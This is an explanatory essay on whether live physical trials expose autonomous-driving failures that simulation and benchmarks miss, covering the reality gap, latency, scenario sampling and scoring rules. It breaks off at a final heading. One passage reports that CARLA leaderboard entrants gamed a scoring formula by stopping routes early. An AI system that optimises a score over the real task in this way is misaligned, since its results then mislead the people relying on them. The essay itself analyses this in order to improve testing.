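# Whether live physical trials reveal AI failures that simulation and benchmarks miss

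## What it means for a test to miss a failure

A physical trial is a test in which an AI system moves a real machine, such as a car or a mobile robot, in a real place and in real time. Developers do most of their testing in simulation, where software replaces the vehicle, its sensors or its surroundings, and on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or recorded data with a fixed scoring rule. Both are cheap, safe and easy to repeat. The dispute is over whether they miss failures that a physical trial would expose. Much of the evidence comes from automated driving.

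An automated driving system works in a loop. Perception picks out objects and road structure from camera, radar and laser measurements. Localisation estimates the vehicle's position and motion. Planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration. The vehicle moves, the sensors record a new scene, and the cycle starts again. Some newer systems replace part or all of this chain with a single trained network, but they still work in a loop. In both designs, a small error in one pass changes the input to the next.

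Driving on real roads cannot settle whether an automated driving system is safe. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, reports that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers, and that a software change can require new evidence. Developers therefore combine several kinds of test.

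### From recordings to the public road

The simplest kind of test, an open-loop benchmark, gives the system recorded sensor data from a past drive. A program scores the system's outputs, traditionally by how far they lie from what the original driver did. The system's decisions don't change the next frame of the recording. The test is fast and repeatable, but, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, it cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake. For example, a system that steers ten centimetres too far left in every frame is scored as only slightly wrong each time, but it would drive off the road in a closed-loop test, where its outputs change what happens next.

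Whether an open-loop score predicts closed-loop driving depends on what the score measures. Earlier work cited in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no reliable correlation between closed-loop scores and distance from the original driver's path. A newer open-loop score that accounts for collisions and progress along the route had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a closed-loop score across eight driving methods, though the two scores ranked some pairs of methods in opposite order. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop scores to the structure of the tests, since an open-loop test scores a system in situations that an expert driver reached rather than in those the system's own driving brought about, as a closed-loop test does.

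Closed-loop simulation computes the consequences of the driving software's actions. The software is the real product, but everything it interacts with is simulated. This can include time. CARLA's *Foundations*, part of the documentation of an open-source driving simulator, describes a mode in which the simulated world waits for the driving program, so the car doesn't move while a slow computation finishes. Other set-ups replace the simulated parts with physical ones, one at a time. In a test on a public road, nothing is simulated, and the tester cannot control the traffic or weather.

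| Test | What is real | What stands in for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop benchmark | Sensor data and traffic, as recorded | A recording that ignores the system's decisions |
| Closed-loop simulation (software-in-the-loop) | The driving software | Models of vehicle, sensors, road and traffic |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and a physical part, such as the on-board computer | Models of whatever that part senses or moves |
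| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A moving vehicle | A partly or wholly virtual scene |
| Mixed reality | A moving vehicle and its own sensor signals | Virtual objects blended into those signals |
| Closed course | Vehicle, sensors, road surface, weather | Dummies and scripted cars in place of traffic |
| Public road | Everything | Nothing |

The labels "physical" and "simulated" are imprecise because a test can combine real and simulated parts. A real vehicle can drive among virtual cars, and driving software can process a recording of a real street without being in a vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore classify each of six components as real or simulated: the road scene, the other road users, sensing, localisation, the vehicle's mechanics, and the computer running the driving software.

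Companies also do not work through the rows of the table strictly in order. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine engineers and managers at nine companies in six countries, who described going back to earlier kinds of test as software and scenarios changed. They used simulation for large numbers of runs and for dangerous situations, physical hardware for delays and component faults, and public roads for situations that simulation might not represent well enough.

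### Unmodelled, unsampled, unscored

A failure here means that the system breaches a stated requirement within its operational design domain (the roads, weather and speeds the developer intends it for). A test misses a failure when the system passes the test but would fail that way on the road.

Take an invented case. An automated car crosses a bridge at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, some time after rain. It estimates grip from the road it has just covered, which has dried. The bridge deck has not. A van is standing on the deck, and the car starts to brake 27 metres short of it. Under full braking the shortest stopping distance is

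d = v² / (2μg),

where v is the speed, g is gravitational acceleration and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. *VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark for vehicle dynamics, uses a μ of 0.85 for dry asphalt and 0.70 for wet. That gives 24 metres in the dry and 29 in the wet. The car has planned for 24, and it slides into the van at about 19 km/h. Yet the developer had run this very bridge in simulation, rain included, and the car had stopped three metres short every time.

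Perhaps the slide was an **unmodelled failure**, one the simulator could not produce because nothing in it represented the cause. *1st. World and client*, documentation for version 0.9.9 of the CARLA simulator, states that weather changes "do not affect physics" and alter only what the cameras record. A tester who turns on the rain gets a road that looks wet but has dry grip. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneFactory*, compared ten driving simulators and found that only their own sets friction from rainfall and road surface. But it applies a single friction value to a whole simulated world and flattens every road to the same height, so it cannot represent this bridge, with its wet deck between dry approaches. If the cause is missing from the simulator, more runs would not reveal the slide, because every run would end with the car three metres from the van.

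The slide is instead an **unsampled failure** if the simulator could have produced it but nobody ran the conditions. CARLA's *How to add friction triggers* explains how to place an invisible box on the map that changes the friction of a vehicle's wheels while they are inside it. With a box over the deck, the simulated car hits the van. Testers would have to think of that scenario or search widely enough to find it by chance, and the engineers whom Song and colleagues interviewed had no established method for telling when they had covered enough scenarios. CARLA is an example of both kinds of failure here, so it makes sense to classify a failure against the simulator as the testers had set it up, including its version and settings, rather than against the product in general.

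Suppose the simulator now has the right friction for the deck and the van is three metres further away. The car slides to a halt 0.9 metres from the van. If the car was required to stay two metres clear but the scoring rule counts only collisions and completed routes, this is an **unscored failure**, because the car broke the requirement and the run still gets full marks.

Zhu and colleagues measured something close to it. They trained a driving policy on dry roads only, then ran it on 64 road layouts not used in training, once dry and once moderately wet. It reached its goal in 77.9% of cases in the dry and 78.0% in the wet, with a collision rate of 6.3% both times. But the deceleration a car would have needed to avoid hitting a neighbour, taken at each car's worst moment and averaged, rose from 50.2 metres per second squared in the dry to 58.7 in the wet. This measure grows without limit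 as the gap between cars closes, and both values are far beyond what any tyre can deliver, so the rise is a sign of closer calls but a poor guide to how much closer they were.

### What would show that a live trial found something new

A failure at a live event is weak evidence that simulation missed it. If a car hits a barrier at a competition, the team may never have simulated its software, or may have seen the same crash in simulation and run out of time to fix it. Showing that the live trial revealed something requires that the same system passed in simulation and failed live in what was meant to be the same situation, and that someone traced the failure to something the simulation lacked or the testers left out.

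Fremont, Kim and colleagues came near this standard in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They built a digital copy of a Californian test track and ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, in the copy and on a real Lincoln sedan at the track. In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates, and walks on. The centres of the car and pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. They simulated 1,294 cases, 2% of which broke this requirement, then tested seven of the 1,294 in 23 runs on the track, using a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

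Eight of the track runs repeated cases that had failed in simulation, and five of those failed again, one with a collision. The other three were false alarms, the opposite of a miss, because the simulated failure did not recur on the track. The remaining fifteen runs repeated cases that had passed in simulation. One of them failed when the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulated run. The researchers replayed the logs and attributed the failure to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking.

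One failure, a near miss, appeared only in the live trials, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so the dummy may not have set off when the simulated pedestrian did. The researchers knew this, and for four runs with good position logs they simulated the movements measured on the track instead. The near miss was not among those four. It could be an unmodelled failure, or an unsampled one that the simulation would have produced with a slightly different start time.

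A test can also miss a failure by chance. The case behind the near miss failed in one of three live runs, but Fremont and colleagues report only one simulated run of it. If the failure rate in simulation were also one in three, a single run would show no failure two times out of three, while ten runs in a row would show none less than 2% of the time. Repeated runs are informative even in a simulator, because five re-simulations of the same case gave five different trajectories. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) give an example of formal reasoning about how well simulated and real outcomes agree, which they call a first step.

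Tracing the cause of a failure matters because a live test can create problems that would not occur on a road. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart in a virtual street and then on rollers in a laboratory, with printed panels for obstacles. Three problems appeared only in the laboratory. First, the cart often failed to recognise a car, and in many cases its software labelled the panel a "bed", probably because of the white space around the printed car, which no real road would contain. The second problem was a genuine defect. After any braking instruction, even a spurious one, the cart could not speed up again until it had stopped completely. The third, poor detection of obstacles in the camera's blind spot, needed further analysis. On this evidence, only the braking fault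 is clearly relevant to how the cart would behave on a road.

Swapping simulated parts for real ones one at a time makes it easier to find why simulated and real results differ. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested the same driving software for a small car on matched tracks in four conditions: fully simulated, real car with simulated sensor data, real car with virtual objects blended into real sensor data, and fully real. Differences in sensing made the car's behaviour diverge more than differences in its mechanics did. The software ran on the same workstation in all four conditions, which made the comparison fairer but excluded any failure that a slower on-board computer would have caused.

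Testers can use the same logic to classify a failure found in a live trial. If the logs of the old simulated runs already contain it, it was unscored. If it appears when someone enters the measured live conditions into the simulator, it was unsampled. If it still does not appear, but does once someone adds the suspected cause to the model, it was probably unmodelled.

### Reproducing a failure and discovering it

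One objection to that last step is that any failure can be simulated once people know about it, so no failure is out of simulation's reach. The wet bridge example supports this objection. *EViDS* (2026) joins CARLA to CarSim, a vehicle dynamics program. It finds where the tyres touch the road and passes the friction at that spot to the tyre model, so the camera image and the grip come from the same scene. A developer can use it to simulate a wet bridge deck between dry approaches.

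The objection is right that a simulator can reproduce the failure, but someone had to know that patches of low friction matter before building them into the simulator. The tests that existed beforehand could have discovered the failure only if they would have produced it without anyone deliberately putting it there.

By that measure, simulation discovers many failures. Fremont and colleagues did not know in advance which combinations of delay, walking distance and hesitation would bring the car too close, and they found no simple rule connecting those settings to collisions. The simulated search found the failing cases, and track tests confirmed some of them. On the track, about eight people spent half a day setting up and another half day completing around 25 runs. Simulation is much faster for finding failures within the space the simulator represents, but it finds none outside that space.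 Live trials have an advantage there, although they are not the only way to find such failures. An engineer who remembered that bridges dry slowly could have predicted the slide without a trial.

The objection also means that any claim that simulation misses a failure applies only to a particular version of the simulator. A failure that is unmodelled in one version may be only unsampled in the next, which is a large benefit to developers because they can then rerun the case after every software update. Failures found in live trials do not always become repeatable cases, however. One tester told Song and colleagues of critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions, and the people interviewed had no general remedy. Such a failure did happen, but nobody can say whether a simulator would have caught it, and developers have no case to rerun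 after a fix.

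## How simulated driving differs from real driving

When a car passes a test in simulation and fails it on a track, the simulator may have represented the world wrongly, or one of the two results may have been due to chance. A 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguishes these explanations. The reality gap is the difference between a simulation's output, such as a camera image, a braking distance or a whole drive, and its real counterpart. Simulator randomness, which software engineers call flakiness, is variation between runs of the same simulated test. This randomness makes the reality gap harder to measure but is not part of it.

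Suppose the car on the wet bridge stops after 23.8, 24.0 and 24.2 metres in three simulated runs, and after 28.7, 29.0 and 29.3 metres in three real ones. The simulated runs differ from one another because of randomness in the simulator, while the five-metre difference between the two averages is the reality gap. Another thousand simulated runs would make the 24-metre average more precise but would not shrink the gap.

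A simulator that starts from the same random seed should in theory repeat a test exactly, but *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (several programs running at once, in an order that varies) as reasons it may not. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation in CARLA between runs with identical starting conditions. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky.

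*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to run each test in two simulators and put more trust in the results on which they agree. This helps with errors specific to one simulator, but it doesn't reveal errors that both share, such as giving a wet road the grip of a dry one.

Some differences between simulated and real driving don't affect a test result. A simulated street can look unconvincing without changing how the car drives. But if the car brakes at the last possible moment, a timing error of a few milliseconds can turn a pass into a crash. To show that a difference matters, researchers have to trace its effect from the sensor data or vehicle dynamics, through the car's behaviour, to the test result. Few studies measure enough to do this. Of the 235 studies in the survey, 61 measured at least two of sensor data, driving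 behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes, and three measured all four.

### Tyres, sensors and computers

*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2026) divides the sources of the gap between simulated and real driving into three layers. The physical layer covers tyres, grip and the actuators that steer and brake. The sensing and estimation layer, which the paper calls "cyber", covers the car's measurements and its estimate of its own position. The execution layer covers processor load, job scheduling and the resulting delay. The paper focuses on racing because a race car has almost no margin for error in any of the three.

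Cornering shows why margin matters. On a flat bend of radius r, the highest speed the tyres can hold is

v = √(μgr),

with μ for friction and g for gravity, as before. If the simulator uses a μ of 0.85 on a bend of 100 metres' radius, the limit is 104 km/h. If the true value is 0.80, the limit is 101 km/h. A commuter car taking the bend at 50 km/h uses about a quarter of the available grip either way, and the error makes no difference. A racing planner that aims for 104 km/h sends the car off the outside of the bend.

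To measure how much detail a vehicle model needs, Sagmeister and colleagues built a detailed model of a race car, simplified it in several ways, and compared more than 550 simulated runs with data from a real lap at Monza (*Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, 2026). The real car reached 267 km/h and cornered at up to 15 metres per second squared, about one and a half times gravity. How far a developer can simplify the model depends on the application. *DynLimit* (2026), a simulation benchmark for planning and control, adds that the effect of a simplification varies with how close the car is to its acceleration limit. A model that is accurate enough for town driving may therefore be inaccurate for an emergency swerve.

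Even a detailed model leaves out some of a real car's behaviour. *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing* (2026) compares a simulated lap with a real one. The real engine responded more slowly because of turbo lag, so the simulated car gained speed and its rear tyres began to slide slightly too early. Small errors in the car's motion led to errors in its distance from the intended line.

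The real car on that lap also swung from side to side more than the simulated one, which the researchers attribute to sensing delays and noise in its estimated position. Simulators often assume simple noise and perfectly regular sensor timing. On a real car, distant objects return few laser points, camera images blur, data from different sensors arrive at different times, and the position estimate drifts. Researchers have studied these problems unevenly. In the survey, 84 studies dealt only with perception. None focused on localisation as an aspect of the gap between simulation and reality, although seven included position estimation among their research targets.

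The execution layer is the easiest to overlook because a simulator can remove it entirely. On a real car, perception, planning and control share one set of processors, and the time they need changes from cycle to cycle. If a simulator pauses until the driving program responds, slow computation does not delay the simulated car's reactions.

### What a delay costs at speed

A driving command always rests on old measurements. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the arithmetic. If L is the delay between sensing and acting, a car at speed v has moved

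Δs = vL

by the time the command takes effect. At 252 km/h a car covers 70 metres per second, so a delay of 50 milliseconds puts it 3.5 metres from where the planner thinks it is. At 50 km/h the same delay is worth 0.7 metres. The car's heading changes too, by its turning rate times L. For a car cornering at 15 metres per second squared at 252 km/h, that comes to about 0.6 degrees in 50 milliseconds. Under braking, the delay adds the same vL to the stopping distance:

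d = v² / (2a) + vL,

where a is the greatest deceleration the car can achieve.

A well-designed planner can compensate for much of this delay. If the expected delay is 50 milliseconds, the planner can predict where the car will be 50 milliseconds from now and plan from there. The remaining error is the car's speed multiplied by the difference between the actual and expected delays, so an unexpected delay does more harm than a long but steady one.

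Tail latency, meaning a system's longest delays, matters more than the average. Suppose one system always takes 60 milliseconds per cycle, while another takes 40 milliseconds in 99 cycles out of 100 and 300 in the remaining one. The second is faster on average, at 42.6 milliseconds, but during its slow cycle a car moving at 70 metres per second travels 21 metres, 18 more than a planner expecting 40 milliseconds has allowed for. At 20 cycles a second, this happens about every five seconds. Maghsoumi and Fallah therefore want racing teams to publish the whole distribution of delays, or at least the 95th and 99th percentiles.

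The long delays also tend to come when the car has the most to react to. Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023) found in *COLA* that dense traffic causes bursts of computation and memory use, which can slow the computer. Their redesign improved the worst-case delay by a factor of 1.65 and the average by 1.3, and avoided 93% of accidents in their tests with Apollo.

Weng and Yun measured how driving deteriorates as the delay grows. They ran a camera-based driving network in CARLA and kept each old command in force for a set time before applying the new one. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed between 92% and 100% of its routes, depending on the version of the network. At 200 milliseconds, it completed at most 8% and collided in at least 83% of runs. Each figure comes from only 12 runs, so 8% is one completed route, but the drop between 100 and 200 milliseconds is too large to be chance.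 Some of it may come from the car receiving fewer commands, because from 100 milliseconds upwards the researchers also lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay. Maghsoumi and Fallah expect a similarly sharp drop in racing, but their curve is an illustration and isn't based on measurements.

The experiment took place entirely in simulation, so simulators can represent delay. But testers have to add the delay and choose a realistic amount. Simulation can reveal failures caused by slow computing only if they do, because otherwise the simulated world waits for the software to finish.

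### How small errors compound

Maghsoumi and Fallah argue that failures on real cars rarely originate in a single layer. A much simplified steering controller shows how errors can combine. Let e be the car's distance from its intended line. The controller steers back towards the line at a rate proportional to the last distance it knows, which is L seconds old:

de/dt = −k · e(t − L),

where k is the strength of the correction. By a standard result in control theory, the car settles onto its line only if k times L is below π/2, or about 1.57. Above that, each correction arrives so late that it pushes the car further past the line than before, and the swings grow.

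Suppose that k is 8 per second in the simulator and L is 100 milliseconds. Their product is 0.8, about half the limit. The real car differs in three small ways. Its steering responds 40% more strongly than the model's, its position estimate arrives 25 milliseconds later, and its busy processor adds another 25 milliseconds. With any one or two of these errors, the product is at most 1.4 and the car remains stable. With all three, the product is 11.2 × 0.15, or 1.68, which is over the limit, and the car weaves from side to side until it leaves the road. Testing each layer with the other two perfect would not have revealed this failure.

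Real controllers are more elaborate than this, and good ones keep a larger margin. But the example shows why a simulation with accurate components can still be wrong about the whole car, and why a race car that is driving smoothly can lose control with little warning.

### The same car in four kinds of test

The 2025 experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues partly separated the layers on real hardware. It used a small electric car with a camera and a depth sensor, and a digital copy of the car and its tracks. The four conditions were software only, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed reality and fully real.

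The tests covered two driving systems. One was a single network that turned camera images into driving commands, trained on nearly 180,000 samples from real laps. The other was a modular system that grouped points from the depth sensor into obstacles, planned a path around them and followed it. Both systems drove an easy course with obstacles on straight stretches, a hard course with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and a course in a different room with an unfamiliar background. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

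| System and course | Software only | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
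| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Software-only simulation failed the camera network on a course that the real car completed every time, and passed it in a room where the real car failed every time. It also missed all the modular system's failures on the hard course. Mixed reality gave the right number of failures in every row. Its paths were also close to the real ones, although less so for the modular system. The researchers measured closeness by the Fréchet distance, which is roughly the largest gap between two paths when both are followed in order. On the hard course, the distance from the real path fell from 3.25 metres in software to 0.30 in mixed reality for the camera network, and from 1.37 to 0.84 for the modular system.

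The modular system's failures are the most informative because the researchers traced their cause. When the researchers bypassed the depth sensor's obstacle detection and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, the real car completed all eight runs. The failures therefore came from perception, and the simulated depth sensor was too clean to produce them. This case meets the standard for a failure that simulation missed. But the sample is small. Even if the true failure rate were the same in both settings, four failures in sixteen runs would all occur in the same setting about 8% of the time.

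The simulated mechanics were also inaccurate. Under identical throttle commands, the real car travelled 2.87 metres and the simulated car went 0.87 metres further. The simulated car's left-turn radius was 0.98 metres, compared with 1.79 for the real car. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing, which uses a real car's motion, removed nearly all of this error, but the camera network still failed all five runs on the hard course. When the modular system had the true obstacle positions, its simulated and real paths differed by only 0.25 metres.

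Sensing errors may not outweigh mechanical ones in a full-size car at speed. The small car averaged about 0.6 metres per second in the throttle tests, so it would travel three centimetres during a 50-millisecond delay. Motion-capture cameras at the corners of each track gave the modular system its position, and the shared workstation removed differences in computing delay. The experiment therefore compared mechanics and perception but left out localisation and execution, the parts of the gap that the survey found least studied. The researchers add that their simulator's plain graphics may have widened the gap for the camera network.

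An earlier experiment with the same type of car also found errors in both directions. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) tested three lane-keeping networks over 642 single laps, half on an 11-metre indoor track and half in a digital copy of it. In ordinary driving, the car's position in its lane differed significantly between the two, although the steering commands did not. This would be expected if small differences build up in closed loop.

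In the 642 laps, the networks drove using altered camera images. With blur, noise, artificial fog and similar distortions, the car left the track for good in 152 of 285 simulated laps and 191 of 285 real ones. But adversarial images, which contain small alterations calculated to mislead a network, led to worse results in simulation in 16 of 36 cases and never to worse results on the track. Real images vary more, which seems to make such attacks less effective. The researchers trained separate networks for the simulated and the real car, so part of the difference may come from training. The 2025 experiment avoided this problem by using the same system throughout.

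Stocco and colleagues also found that simulation can help choose which physical tests to run. Of 86 tests that the simulated car passed, the real car failed 25. They had measured the network's uncertainty in each simulated run by switching off random parts of the network and recording how much its steering predictions varied. If they had limited the real laps to tests with above-median uncertainty, they would have driven 42 laps instead of 86 and still caught 21 of the 25 failures.

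### Narrowing the gap

Defenders of simulation can reply that the gap between simulated and real driving is an engineering problem that engineers are working on. Of the 235 studies in the survey, 179 tried to reduce it.

The most direct method is parameter fitting. Engineers record how the real car responds, then adjust the simulated tyres, mass and actuators until the simulated car responds the same way. This corrects the physical layer but not the other two. It can work well. *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing* reports that the real car reproduced the peak tracking errors first seen in simulation. But grip changes with temperature, speed and road surface, and a fit covers only the kinds of driving that were recorded. The digital copy in the four-way experiment matched right turns far better than left turns, probably because its makers had calibrated it on right turns.

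Developers who do not know the right values for friction, sensor noise and other conditions can also train the driving system on a wide range of them, changing the values from one training run to the next. This method, called domain randomisation, addresses the physical and sensing layers, but Maghsoumi and Fallah note that it does not usually address execution. A system trained this way should cope better with a road that differs from the simulator, but the simulator used to test it is no more accurate and will still miss failures whose causes it does not include. If the range is too wide, the system becomes overcautious, which is a disadvantage in a race.

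Testers can change a simulated drive by injecting faults. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting for an Autonomous Racing* (Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, 2025) describes a module that intercepts messages between the parts of a race car's software and can delay a message, add noise or a constant error, multiply a value or repeat an old one. In one scenario on the Las Vegas oval, the car starts at 270 km/h, 100 metres behind an opponent travelling at 220 km/h. As it begins to overtake, it loses its satellite positioning and optical sensors, and data from its motion sensors and laser-based position estimate start to arrive 100 milliseconds late. The car wobbles, completes the pass and stops safely. When the laser-based estimate is delayed by 500 milliseconds, in which time the car covers 37.5 metres, the car loses track of its position, hits the opponent and leaves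 the track. Testers can raise the delay in steps from 100 to 500 milliseconds to find where the system fails.

The team also recreated a fault from a 2024 race in Abu Dhabi, where a 400-millisecond gap in motion-sensor data had led their car to stop itself. In the simulator, they let the car keep driving, and it stayed close to its intended path until the uncertainty in its position passed a safety threshold. This test would be too risky to try on a track, where a crash can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

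Fault injection can test the sensing and execution layers, but only with faults that testers can specify, and it does not make the simulated tyres more realistic. The team's simulator produces no laser or camera data, so a bad position estimate cannot arise from the simulated scene and testers have to set it themselves. The simulator runs on laptops and workstations, so it also does not reproduce the load on the car's computer. In the Abu Dhabi case, the team knew what to inject because it had already seen the fault at a live event.

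Neural rendering reconstructs the appearance of a street from the camera and laser recordings of a real drive, then generates what the sensors would have recorded from a different position. This narrows the gap between simulation and reality in the perception part of the sensing layer, but not in mechanics or timing. It can also introduce artefacts and takes extra computing time. The rendering is least certain when the system under test swerves away from the recorded path, which is when a safety test needs it most. No recordings exist from those new positions, and a good match along the original path doesn't prove that the rendering is accurate there.

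Execution is the least studied layer, although it can determine whether a fast car stays on the track. Only two of the 179 studies modelled the timing of computing hardware, one by calibrating against measurements from a real processor and the other by injecting delays. Six used the physical controller in a hardware-in-the-loop test, which reproduces its real computing delays without a moving car.

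A last approach leaves the simulator's errors in place and corrects its results with live data. Sim2Val, a method that the survey describes, runs the same tests in both settings and uses a statistical tool called a control variate. In its standard form, the corrected estimate is

R = r − β(s − S),

where r is the average result of a few real runs, s is the average of their simulated copies, S is the average of a much larger simulated set, and β is a weight that depends on how closely simulated and real results move together. Suppose that a car keeps an average of 3.1 metres from pedestrians in 20 real runs, 3.6 metres in the simulated copies, and 3.8 metres in 2,000 simulated runs of the same kind. The 20 cases were slightly harder than usual, so with a β of 1 the estimate for the real car rises to 3.3 metres. If simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.9, this needs only about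 a fifth as many real runs as an estimate from real runs alone.

The correction covers errors from all three layers, because the real runs contain all of them. It improves the estimate of an average but does not find rare failures. If the real car fails once in a thousand runs for a reason that the simulator lacks, 20 real runs have a 98% chance of containing no such failure, in which case the corrected estimate will not reflect it.

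## How a single score hides failures, and what several metrics add

Even a simulator that matched the real world perfectly would miss failures if its scoring rule ignored them or if nobody tested the conditions that cause them. Widely used driving benchmarks have both problems.

### Distance from a recorded drive

The traditional open-loop score is average displacement error, the distance between the car's planned position and the human driver's recorded one, averaged over the next few seconds. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by a research group that helps to run driving benchmarks, gives the example of a human driving at 100 km/h. If the system plans to follow the same lane at 70 km/h, its planned position falls another 8.3 metres behind the human's every second. Measured every half-second over four seconds, the error averages 18.75 metres. If the system keeps to 100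 km/h but swerves 1.8 metres to the right and off the road, the error averages 0.90 metres, so the swerve scores about twenty times better than the safe change of speed.

Displacement error counts a metre along the lane the same as a metre across it, although a car often has tens of metres to spare lengthwise and less than one sideways. It also counts any departure from one driver's choice as an error. Among the seven methods compared in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, UniAD had the smallest displacement error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest closed-loop score. Hydra-NeXt had the best closed-loop score, with a displacement error of 0.92 metres.

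Easy test cases make the problem worse. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), about 75% of the scenarios in nuScenes, a popular collection of recorded drives, are simple straight driving. A small network given only the car's own motion, with no camera or laser data, had displacement errors on nuScenes as low as those of the best systems of its time.

### What NAVSIM repairs

NAVSIM, the benchmark that the 2024 paper introduced, replaces the comparison with a short simulation. The system receives real sensor data from one moment and submits a plan for the next four seconds. A simple vehicle model follows the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for the scene is

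score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12,

where every term lies between 0 and 1:

- NC (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area.
- EP (ego progress) compares the car's progress with what a rule-based planner could safely achieve.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car ever comes too close to a collision, assuming that it holds its speed and heading.
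- C (comfort) depends on limits for acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

In a simplified version of this score, KE:SAI gives the slower car 0.70 and the swerving car 0.

NAVSIM also filters its scenes. On the full set of recordings, a policy of holding speed and direction scored 79%, compared with 91% for the human driver. The filter removed scenes that this policy handled well, along with scenes where the human scored badly, often because of labelling errors. On the remaining scenes, the simple policy scored 22% and the human 95%.

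The scoring still misses several kinds of failure. As in other open-loop tests, errors cannot accumulate and other drivers do not react. The original version also ignores traffic lights and stop signs, and it doesn't count a crash when the car is hit from behind, even if the car caused it by making a needless emergency stop.

Averaging across scenes can also hide a crash, even though the crash sets the score for its own scene to zero. A planner that scores 0.95 in 99 scenes and crashes in the hundredth averages about 0.94, almost the same as a planner that scores 0.94 in every scene and never crashes.

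NAVSIM's second version scores traffic-light compliance and lane keeping. It also tests recovery, using images generated in advance from positions near the end of the first plan. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that the benchmark waives any penalty the human driver would also have received. A car therefore isn't penalized for crossing a line to pass an obstacle if the human did the same, but neither is a system that runs a red light when the human also ran it.

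### The CARLA driving score

CARLA's public leaderboard tests systems in closed loop over whole routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the driving score for a route as

driving score = R × P, with P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where R is the percentage of the route completed, nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle, 0.60 for hitting a static object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic can add up to 0.4 for each quarter of the route.

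A car that completes its route but hits a pedestrian gets a driving score of 100 × 1/(1 + 1), or 50. A car that drives faultlessly to the halfway point, then stops and never moves again, gets 50 × 1, also 50. The score does not distinguish these failures, although the first could kill someone and the second would probably only require a tow.

How many points an infraction deducts also depends on the car's earlier infractions. Running a red light lowers a car's score from 100 to 71 if it has a clean record, but only from 50 to 42 if it has already hit a pedestrian.

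This formula replaced one that multiplied the penalties together, as CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets out. In the multiplied version used by *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.60. If a car hits one vehicle in every quarter of the route, the two formulas give these scores:

| Route completed | Penalties multiplied | Leaderboard 2.1 |
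|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.0 | 14.7 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| 75% | 16.2 | 24.2 |
| 100% | 13.0 | 26.3 |

Under the multiplied formula, the car scores highest by stopping halfway. CARLA reports that entrants had discovered this and were looking for the best moment to stop, so it changed the formula in March 2025. The new formula removes the incentive to stop early when infractions occur at a steady rate, but not when the danger is concentrated in one place. For example, a car might drive 60% of a route without an infraction and then reach a crossing where it would hit a pedestrian. It scores 60 if it stops for good before the crossing, and 50 if it hits the pedestrian and finishes the route.

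### AlpaSim and the limits of closing the loop

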